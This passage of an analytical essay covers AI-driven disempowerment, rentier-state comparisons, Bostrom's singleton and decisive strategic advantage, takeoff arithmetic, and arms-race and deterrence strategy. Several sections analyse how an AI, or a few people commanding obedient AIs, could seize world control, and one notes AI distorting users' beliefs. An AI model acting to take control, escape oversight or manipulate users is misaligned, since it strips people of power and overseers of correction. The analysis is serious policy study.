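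A remedy in one place can therefore make failure in another more serious, but the remedy need not fail. The same connections let voters restrain companies through the state. Harmful influences will prevail only if something favors them, and Kulveit and colleagues think competition does, because countries and companies that keep people in charge will fall behind those that do not.

The loss could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people grow richer while controlling less. If a family's wealth grows by 5 percent a year and the economy by 20 percent, after twenty years the family is 2.7 times as rich, but its share of the economy is only 7 percent of what it was. In the absolute case, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. The paper proposes measuring AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, taxing AI revenue, requiring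 human oversight of critical decisions, and building faster democratic procedures. According to the paper, limits on AI will serve mostly as stopgaps, because people gain more from evading limits that sacrifice more value, and nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare advanced AI with oil. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource instead of taxes on its people. According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Oil weakens the first reason, and AI could weaken it further, since oil still needs some workers and eventually runs out. Rudolf Laine published the core of the argument in December 2024, and Drago named it in an earlier solo essay, also titled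 *The Intelligence Curse*.

Drago and Laine argue that even if people will always want human teachers, as the usual reply goes, the problem is who would pay for the schools. A government that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to educate anyone, even if parents want it to.

Drago and Laine's series mentions Drexler once, in a note on AI systems that work as tools for people. The note links to his 2019 report on AI, and the series does not mention *Engines of Creation*. His later approach, which the EA Forum page *Eric Drexler* calls Comprehensive AI Services, treats advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent. So Drago and Laine build on Drexler for a remedy, while their warning is another parallel to his work.

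Drexler wanted the right governments to lead the race for the technology. Drago and Laine take nearly the opposite view. They think that concentrating AI in one government's hands is the most likely way to bring on the curse, and that a pandemic or cyberattack involving AI would give governments an excuse to do it. They therefore want to guard against such disasters first, by monitoring wastewater for pathogens, screening orders for synthetic DNA and rewriting insecure software. Next they would spread AI widely, favouring tools that make workers more productive over systems that replace them. Finally they would strengthen democracy with campaign finance reform and faster courts and legislatures, and forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards. They also suggest fact-checking modelled on Community Notes, which attaches readers' corrections to posts on the social network X and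 does part of what Drexler hoped hypertext would do.

### What oil has done to democracy

The comparison with oil can be partly tested. In a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that those more dependent on oil and mineral exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that their governments could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for larger security forces.

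Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Oil countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil from foreign companies and began keeping most of the profits.

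If that reply is correct, it matters a great deal who owns the AI. A government that owned its country's AI would resemble the oil states after 1970. A government that taxed private AI companies would depend on them, so the old bargain of taxes for representation would favour those companies' owners. Ordinary citizens could lose out to the government in the first case and to the owners in the second.

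Oil wealth also produces very different results under similar rulers. Drago and Laine report a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both autocracies that received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan did not need his subjects' taxes, but he had spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion.

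So the second reason can still matter a great deal after the first has gone. This makes automated policing a greater danger than automated offices, and Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and drones to make revolt hopeless. They cite research on the ancient shift from bronze to iron as a precedent. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth spread more widely once rulers needed large numbers of infantry.

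Norway is the standard exception. Its people benefit from a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $300,000 per person, and its democracy is among the strongest in the world. It had stable elections, honest officials and a free press before it found oil in 1969. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti that fits this pattern: most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway's government still needs its workers. Oil supplies only about 30 percent of the government's revenue, and most Norwegian adults have jobs.

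Some of the other examples are weaker, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, which Drago and Laine cite because nearly three quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day despite its estimated $24 trillion of minerals. Those minerals are still in the ground, so the government earns nothing from them, and war explains much of the poverty. The small Gulf monarchies raise a different difficulty because foreigners do most of the work there but have almost no political rights. Being useful is therefore not enough to give people power; they must also be able to withhold their work without being deported.

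### If wages paid half as much tax

Drago and Laine suggest watching for government revenue that looks less like a typical rich country's and more like an oil state's. American figures show how much a fall in wages would shift revenue in that direction.

In the 2025 fiscal year the US government collected about $5.24 trillion, including $1.75 trillion in payroll taxes and $2.66 trillion in individual income tax. Wages make up about two thirds of the income Americans report. If they also account for two thirds of income tax, or $1.77 trillion, then taxes on wages raised $3.52 trillion, or 67 percent of the total. Taxes on profits, dividends and other income from capital raised about $1.34 trillion, and customs duties and smaller items raised the remaining $0.38 trillion.

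If labour's share of national income fell from 60 to 30 percent, with total income and tax rates on wages unchanged, revenue from wages would halve to $1.76 trillion. Capital's share would rise from 40 to 70 percent, so income from capital would grow by three quarters. Total tax revenue would depend on how much of that growth the government could tax.

| Taxes on capital | Total revenue | Share from wages |
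|---|---|---|
| Today | $5.24 trillion | 67% |
| Bring in no more than today | $3.48 trillion | 51% |
| Grow in line with capital income | $4.49 trillion | 39% |
| Rise until total revenue recovers | $5.24 trillion | 34% |

Wages would still supply between a third and a half of revenue. Capital would supply most of the rest, a larger share than Norway gets from oil but smaller than the 75 percent Saudi Arabia gets. The calculation slightly overstates the share from wages, because lower pay would also push many workers into lower tax brackets.

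The government in the last row of this table taxes capital most heavily. It depends least on workers and is best able to support people who have lost their jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this dilemma, in which redistribution protects people's incomes but weakens their influence over the state as taxpayers.

### Is AI replacing workers?

The Remote Labor Index is the best direct test of whether AI can do paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) with 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic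 reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, against about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This does not mean AI can do 41 percent of jobs. The index leaves out physical work, teamwork and projects that require talking to the client, and it does not test whether an agent can find customers or learn a company's habits over several years.

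Still, an agent need not succeed most of the time to take work from people. Suppose a client first tries an agent, which costs $50 including the time to check the result, and hires a $200 freelancer only if the agent fails. The average cost is

$50 + (1 − success rate) × $200

At a success rate of 2.5 percent this comes to $245, so going straight to the freelancer is cheaper. At 21 percent it is $208, still slightly more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3 percent it is $167, so trying the model first saves money, and freelancers lose about two projects in five. On these assumptions, the best models became worth trying first within the past year.

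Employment figures had shown much less by the end of 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found from payroll records that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Drago and Laine predicted that companies would stop hiring beginners before replacing senior staff. But the Yale Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived, and unemployment was 4.4 percent that December.

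Labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. It had been drifting down since about 2000, so AI cannot explain most of the fall. All these figures are good evidence that AI had not yet replaced workers on a large scale, but they predate the models that do best on the Remote Labor Index, so they are poor evidence about what the newer models will do.

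### Votes, shares and AI delegates

Retired people do no paid work, but governments in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. So people who lose their jobs to AI may still keep control of their governments, as long as their votes count and the law protects their property. Some researchers argue that institutions will slow the spread of AI. If they are right, voters will also have time to write new rules before they need them.

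Kulveit and colleagues would answer that laws depend on the officials, judges and soldiers who enforce them, who have so far been humans with families among the voters. Pensioners also live alongside workers who expect to grow old. Pensioners' power shows that people who do not work can keep their influence in a society where most adults work, but no country has tested whether this holds when almost everyone is retired.

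Shareholders might be safer than voters because they would own the machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites a counterexample from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, that of England's landed aristocrats, who entered the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats owned land, which was becoming less important, while AI shareholders would own what was becoming more important. The aristocrats' decline also took generations and left many of them rich. Their example is a better warning to people whose savings are in a house, and it illustrates relative loss far better than absolute loss.

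A more basic objection is that handing authority to AI may not make people lose control permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the argument into four steps: authority passes to AI, people lose meaningful influence, they lose any realistic means of getting it back, and the loss becomes permanent. Evidence for the first step is not evidence for the rest. A government may let AI run its tax office and still keep the right to overrule it, staff who could replace it, and a parliament that can change the arrangement. Concentrated power is not necessarily permanent either, since societies have broken up monopolies and removed dictators.

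This objection is sound, and most of the evidence so far concerns only the first step. The reply is that people would also be handing over the means of correction. A parliament cannot take back the tax office if nobody in the country still knows how to run one, or if the only people able to check the AI's work rely on the same AI. Governments could test this by switching such systems off for a week each year and seeing whether the staff can cope.

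Other critics doubt that the process would have time to finish. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted AI progress, which a recession, a war or a collapse in investment could stop. This objection is stronger against scenarios in which AI undermines the economy that pays for it than against *Gradual Disempowerment*, where the economy may boom while people lose control of it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *The Intelligence Curse* also appeared, argued that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to escape human control, so there would be little point in worrying about jobs. That may be true of complete automation, but a government can lose much of its need for workers long before then.

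The most hopeful proposal is to give people AI that represents them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests and keep up with automated institutions. Drago and Laine want policymakers to consult such delegates to learn what the public thinks. A delegate might, however, change what its owner wants. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, looked for this kind of influence in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found a severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in a thousand. But users tended to rate conversations with such potential more highly than others, so companies that train AI to please its users could make the problem worse.

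A faithful delegate would not solve Drexler's problem, because a government can know what people want and still have no reason to provide it. Drago and Laine offer a partial reason. They imagine agents so closely fitted to their owners' judgment and local knowledge that companies would pay to use them. The owners would pay tax on this income, so the government would need them again. This works only if companies cannot copy the knowledge and do without the owner, which is why Drago and Laine also want individuals and small businesses to keep their data from large AI companies.

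## Bostrom's claim that a single power may come to rule the world

Drexler wanted democracies to develop AI and molecular machines before oppressive states could. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) cited *Engines of Creation* for the broader claim that any agency with a decisive lead in either technology, democratic or not, could stop others from catching up and might end up governing the world. Bostrom thought such a power would probably emerge eventually. His *Superintelligence* (2014) explained how AI could bring this about quickly.

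### What a singleton is

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. The United Nations can do neither, since the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto action against themselves and it cannot tax anyone.

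Taken literally, the first power is impossible. Technically Exists' blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) points out that no agency could survive the end of the universe. For political purposes, it is enough that no rival could overthrow the agency.

A singleton could take very different forms, so the term doesn't indicate how free people would be. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to resist. Such a machine might enforce only a few background rules, such as a ban on war, and people might hardly notice it. A singleton could even be a moral code without any government behind it. If the code tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders, then once enough people follow it, everyone else benefits from joining, and the code may spread until it directs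 the whole world.

Bostrom grouped such different arrangements together because they could all solve global coordination problems. In an arms race, two states may each spend 5 percent of their income on weapons when both would be just as safe spending 1 percent, but neither dares to cut first. A singleton could make both states cut their spending. Bostrom also hoped it could prevent both a wasteful race to colonise space and competition that slowly turns humanity into something terrible. His later vulnerable world hypothesis adds to this case for strong global control.

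Bostrom also thought a singleton could prevent one state, group or person from using a decisive technological lead to harm or rob everyone else. He acknowledged that whoever held such a lead might well form a singleton of their own, so he was recommending one world power as protection against another. He preferred a singleton formed in advance because he thought it could share the benefits more fairly.

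The main danger of a singleton, in Bostrom's words, is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When a state goes bad today, competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, people can leave, and better-run countries set an example. East Germans watched West German television for decades, and in 1989 thousands escaped through Hungary. Nobody could escape from a bad singleton, and good enough surveillance might make it permanent. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could protect itself by preserving a variety of societies within its borders. But it could abolish them if it later turned bad.

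### The historical trend

Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Because he set no date, the claim is weaker than it sounds. If a singleton had a 0.1 percent chance of forming each year and lasted once formed, the chance that one existed would be about 10 percent after a century and 63 percent after a thousand years. Someone who thinks a world government very unlikely in this century can still agree with Bostrom, unless they expect humanity to die out first or to spread through space beyond the reach of any one power.

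As evidence, Bostrom pointed to the historical progression from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances and international bodies. If this trend continues, it ends in a singleton. The long-run decline in the number of independent political units supports him. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that there were several hundred thousand in 1000 BC, and today there are about 200 states.

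Recent figures show no trend toward a single world power. The United Nations had 51 members at its founding in 1945 and now has 193, mainly because the European empires and later the Soviet Union broke up. The largest state's share of the world's population has also fallen, from about a third under China's Qing dynasty around 1800 to about a quarter under the British Empire in 1920 and less than a fifth in India today.

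Bostrom could reply that cooperation has moved to a higher level, as in the European Union. But the EU does not control its territory in his sense, because its members can leave, as Britain did in 2020.

The last step, to a single world state, might also be harder than the earlier ones, because small groups often merged to conquer a neighbour or to resist one, and a world state would have no neighbours. Nuclear weapons allow even a poor country such as North Korea to deter much larger ones. Bostrom noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, so another catastrophe might push states further toward union. Yet both bodies left their members sovereign. The trend toward larger political units therefore gives his hypothesis little support, and the hypothesis depends much more on whether a new technology could give one group an overwhelming lead.

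### How a lead could become decisive

Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* is about what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether the first AI project gets one depends on how far behind the next project is and how fast the takeoff is, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

Bostrom estimated the likely gap between the first project and the second from six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century. The second country achieved human spaceflight about a month after the first, the atom bomb 49 months after, and missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads 60 months after. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, a lead of even a few months lets the first project finish before the second begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects will go through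 it together.

In between, the result depends on when progress speeds up. In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. The leader takes nine months to reach the "crossover", where the AI itself does most of the work of improving AI, and three more to reach superintelligence. Its rival is then still three months from the crossover. Bostrom compared the projects to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the distance between them grows suddenly once the first starts down the other side.

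A simple formula shows how speed turns a gap in time into a gap in capability. If two projects improve at the same steady rate, then

lead = 2^(gap ÷ doubling time)

A leader six months ahead of its rival is about 3 times as capable if capability doubles every 3.6 months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Gap between projects | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
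|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 64 times |
| 9 months | 1.7 times | 5.7 times | 512 times |

If two projects stay the same number of months apart, halving the time each takes to double its capability squares the ratio between their capabilities. A project that was 3.2 times as capable as its rival would then be about 10 times as capable.

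This is only an illustration, because no measured quantity equals political power. The American economy was many times larger than North Vietnam's, and the United States still lost the war. The formula also gives absurd results if the gap is long. With monthly doubling, a gap of 49 months, like the one between the American and Soviet atom bombs, would produce a lead of more than 500 trillion to one. Shortages of chips, electricity or new ideas would end such growth long before that.

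A country with a decisive lead might also choose not to use it. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann wanted it to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a bomb of their own. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international agency, with no veto to protect countries that broke the rules. Stalin refused because the other members could easily outvote him. Bostrom thought states hold back from world conquest because of the losses it would bring, uncertainty about the result, and a dislike of gambling what they already have. He argued that a superintelligent machine might have none of these reasons for restraint, and that a large enough lead would let anyone conquer the world with few losses.

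### Leaks, slow takeoffs and services

The economist Robin Hanson, whose model of a space race Bostrom cites in the 2005 essay, rejects the idea of one project outgrowing the rest of the world. In a 2008 debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that technology advances as many small innovations accumulate, most of them from outside any one team. These innovations spread because competitors copy products and hire away staff. He argued that a project that tried to do without other people's innovations would fall behind.

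The history of language models supports Bostrom's point about leaks. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's models, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, offered a different reason to doubt a sudden takeoff. He argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at research, somebody will build one that is merely useful, and companies will already be using it. He therefore expected progress to speed up in stages, and the rest of the world to have powerful AI of its own by the time superintelligence arrives. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles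 in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year, against about 3 percent today. Even this "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history, and a lead of a few months could still matter a great deal near its end.

Drexler's later model, set out in his 2019 report, describes AI as a collection of services, with no single machine that might rule the world. Each service does a limited task, such as designing a chip or testing a drug. AI would speed up AI research across an industry, rather than inside one system with its own plans for the world. Today's AI agents already pursue tasks for hours, which makes them look less like narrow tools, though Drexler allowed for agents with limited jobs. His model does little to rule out another kind of singleton, because one company or state could own most of the services.

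Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, answered the first two objections together. His opponents expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which growth spread among many countries through trade and theft, and coalitions kept the strongest in check. They often added that one project could dominate only if it produced more innovations than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo used a toy model to show that a project doesn't need to produce that many. Each project can use every published innovation as well as its own secret ones, so the project that hoards the most has the most innovations available to it.

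Suppose ten projects compete. The leader makes 20 discoveries a month and keeps them all secret, while the other nine make 10 each and publish half. Each month the leader gains the use of 65 new discoveries, its own 20 and the 45 that the others publish. Each rival gains only 50, its own 10 and the 40 that the other eight rivals publish. After ten months the leader is 150 discoveries ahead of each rival, which is three months of a rival's progress, even though the nine together make 90 discoveries a month.

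The result is very different if every secret leaks after six months. Everyone eventually gets all 110 discoveries made each month, and the leader's only advantage is in secrets less than six months old. It has 120 of these and each rival has 30, so its lead stops growing at 90 discoveries, less than one month of progress. Kokotajlo is right that a leader need not outproduce the world, but leaks can keep its lead small, as Hanson argues. They disagree mainly about how long a leading developer can keep its methods secret.

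### Speeds and gaps in 2026

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

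The estimated doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. METR normally treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in those times and for people who failed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

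Each doubling of task length also does not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The formula above would give a project with a 30-minute horizon the same lead over one at 3 minutes as a project at 5 hours has over one at 30 minutes.

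Real work is messier than the tasks used to test models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time. The estimates based on METR's method were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which came from how the companies' own staff use AI. A model can therefore improve very quickly on METR's tasks and still need frequent help in a laboratory.

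Bostrom's argument depends above all on whether AI is speeding up the development of AI. METR examined this inside Anthropic in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. More than half of the increase was probably due to AI doing research, which is the feedback that Good and Bostrom described. In the simple formula, a doubling of speed squares the lead that a given gap provides. If only the leader speeds up, the gap also grows, because the leader makes as much progress in one month as its rival makes in two.

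According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". At least one leading company is therefore hoarding discoveries, as Kokotajlo assumes in his model. The removal also prevents outsiders from checking much of the reasoning behind METR's estimate, and METR itself found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

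Measurements of the gaps between developers are less consistent. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models on an index that combines many tests. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* ("Chinese models all fall out of the top 10: has the AI gap between China and the US widened again?", 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places in early December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 65 points, and the tenth model had 51. These scores cannot be converted into a lead in months, but with three companies so near the top, none is clearly out of reach of the others.

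Estimates of the gap between the United States and China changed sharply during 2026:

- In July, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that Chinese models had been 6 percent behind in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year.
- In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent. China Daily is a state-run newspaper.
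- In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's answers.
- In December, Huxiu reported that the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the best American one on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 4 points in January.

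Part of the increase since January comes from a change to the index, which Artificial Analysis had revised to give more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks. But on the new version, the gap still grew from 12 points to 18 in just over a month. A percentage on one set of tests can therefore fall to a record low shortly before the gap on a harder set widens.

If the nine-month figure is right, the formula gives American models a 5.7-fold lead with a doubling time of 3.6 months. That is a large commercial advantage, but nothing suggests it would let the United States disarm a nuclear power. The lead would become much more dangerous if the doubling time fell to one month while the gap stayed at nine months.

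The number of followers also matters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Having so many competitors makes it more likely that at least one will stay close. Many of them also publish open-weight models, which speeds up the spread of innovations that Hanson described.

### Institutions that set the pace

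A large lead in capability may turn into power only slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of that change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years and will delay the cures. They think many AI executives are technological determinists who expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles, and that some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption.

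Kapoor and colleagues also question the feedback loop. Most tests of AI research use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a longer case in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

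This argument is strong when applied to the economy, because a company cannot automate hospitals, courts and factories in a month if each has its own rules, habits and old equipment. It is weaker when applied to a seizure of power, because someone who wants to rule does not need to cure patients or modernise factories first. An attack on a rival's computers could take days, and a military project would face fewer regulators than a new drug. The attacker would still need weapons, electricity and, at least until machines can replace them, people willing to obey.

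Slow institutions can also be a danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which a century of technological change happens in ten years, while people think no faster than they do now. If events had moved ten times as fast in 1962, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the American government would probably have chosen a much riskier course. A project could gain a decisive lead while parliaments and courts that need months to act were still discussing it.

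### From a ruling machine to a few insiders

*Superintelligence* is mainly about an AI that takes control for itself, although Bostrom also considered states and other human groups. Since then several writers have turned to the danger that a small group of people could use AI to take power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence" separately from takeover by AI. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described in detail how leaders of AI companies, heads of government or military officials might do this. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, but advanced AI controlled by a few people could do much of that work.

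Bostrom thought that human conspirators would be held back by fear of one another. If a hundred people could seize power together, sixty of them might then exclude the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty might exclude the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Each of the hundred has a reason to keep the old rules, because anyone might be excluded next. Bostrom used this argument to show why a single AI could act where people would hesitate, but it applies equally to a person who commands obedient AIs. If AI systems replace most of the hundred, that person needs only a few human partners, and perhaps none.

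Someone could also take over the world using an AI that has no aims of its own. An AI that perfectly obeys its owner would prevent the takeover that worried Bostrom most, one by the AI itself, but would make a takeover by its owner easier. Making AI obedient therefore cannot solve the whole problem, because someone still has to decide whom the AI should obey and which orders it should refuse.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) applies this idea to the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. The project must decide whose instructions the AI will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If an intelligence explosion then gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, its board in effect becomes the government of the world, even if nobody planned it. If the project is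 a private company, its chief executive might outwit, win over or ignore the board and become a dictator.

Forethought thinks a company is less likely to rule the world than a government project. The government has an army and can watch the company, so it can take control of the company once it sees the danger. No higher authority could do the same to a national project, though foreign countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A project run by a group of allied democracies would be harder to stop from outside, but its members could watch one another. Forethought prefers such a group, with a temporary constitution and fixed voting shares, because if votes depended on population, a country able to create digital citizens could outvote the rest.

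Forethought's case for leaving other countries out rests partly on a doubtful calculation. Going from one ruler to a hundred million citizens increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion increases it by only about one more. Forethought concludes that the second step adds much less variety of moral views. That may be true, but a person's claim to a say in world government does not become weaker because many others already have one. People outside the coalition would also have no vote to protect themselves if its members decided to exploit them.

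### Winning a race and losing a republic

The usual argument for an American race to superintelligence is that someone will get it first, and it should not be China. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage and presents the race as a matter of survival for the free world. Other supporters claim a smaller advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of "robust military superiority", which need not mean the ability to rule the world.

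In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's premise for the sake of argument and try to use it to refute his conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any other military, even a nuclear-armed one, and that governments know this. They argue that three dangers follow from these assumptions.

One danger is that an American project could lead to war. China or Russia would see it as a threat to their survival and might attack data centres before it was finished. Secrecy does not remove the danger, because rivals have more reason to attack if they cannot steal the technology, and the American lead disappears if they can.

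The second danger is loss of control, because an AI that can defeat any army would be catastrophic if it stopped obeying. Katzke and Futerman also think one country could gain such a lead only through very rapid progress, since otherwise its rivals would catch up or intervene. But rapid progress leaves little time to learn how to control the system.

The third danger is that winning the race could cost the United States the liberal democracy it raced to save. If the United States wins and its AI obeys, the company, project leader or security agency in charge has the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and other Americans as over China. A race increases this danger because the winner develops the system quickly and in secret, so the public has little chance to decide who will control it.

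Democracy in the United States survived the American nuclear monopoly, but a president could not use atom bombs to arrest opponents, read everybody's messages or run a ministry after its staff had resigned. A superintelligence could help with all of these. Katzke and Futerman want such systems to put constitutional principles above their operators' orders, much as soldiers may refuse an illegal command. That would help only if the people who trained the systems had not changed those principles to suit themselves.

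If racing is so dangerous, both countries should prefer that neither does it. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma and illustrate it with numbers. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the last two numbers the wrong way round, but their text makes the intended order clear.) Let *q* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so a state should hold back if

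10*q* > 1 + *q*

that is, if it thinks there is more than one chance in nine that its rival will too.

This hopeful result depends on governments placing a low value on winning alone. If a government thinks it could win safely and values that at 9, it will hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If it values winning alone above 10, it will race whatever it expects its rival to do, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to set this value low. But the leaders who make the decision may see the third danger as a benefit, because they would be the ones in power, and in that case the payoff to the state is a poor guide to what they will do.

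Even a government that fears superintelligence may race to build it if it fears its rival more. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of a fatal loss of control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, with results just as bad for the United States. Building is then the smaller risk. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement that each side can verify, which would reduce the chance that China builds it. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI, but that may become harder as companies use the same chips and models to serve customers and to do research.

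### Deterrence between AI powers

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that rival states could deter one another from seeking control of the world through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for such control, the others would sabotage its project. They might start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Because each state expects this, none should try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such sabotage is relatively easy and that the major powers are already in this position.

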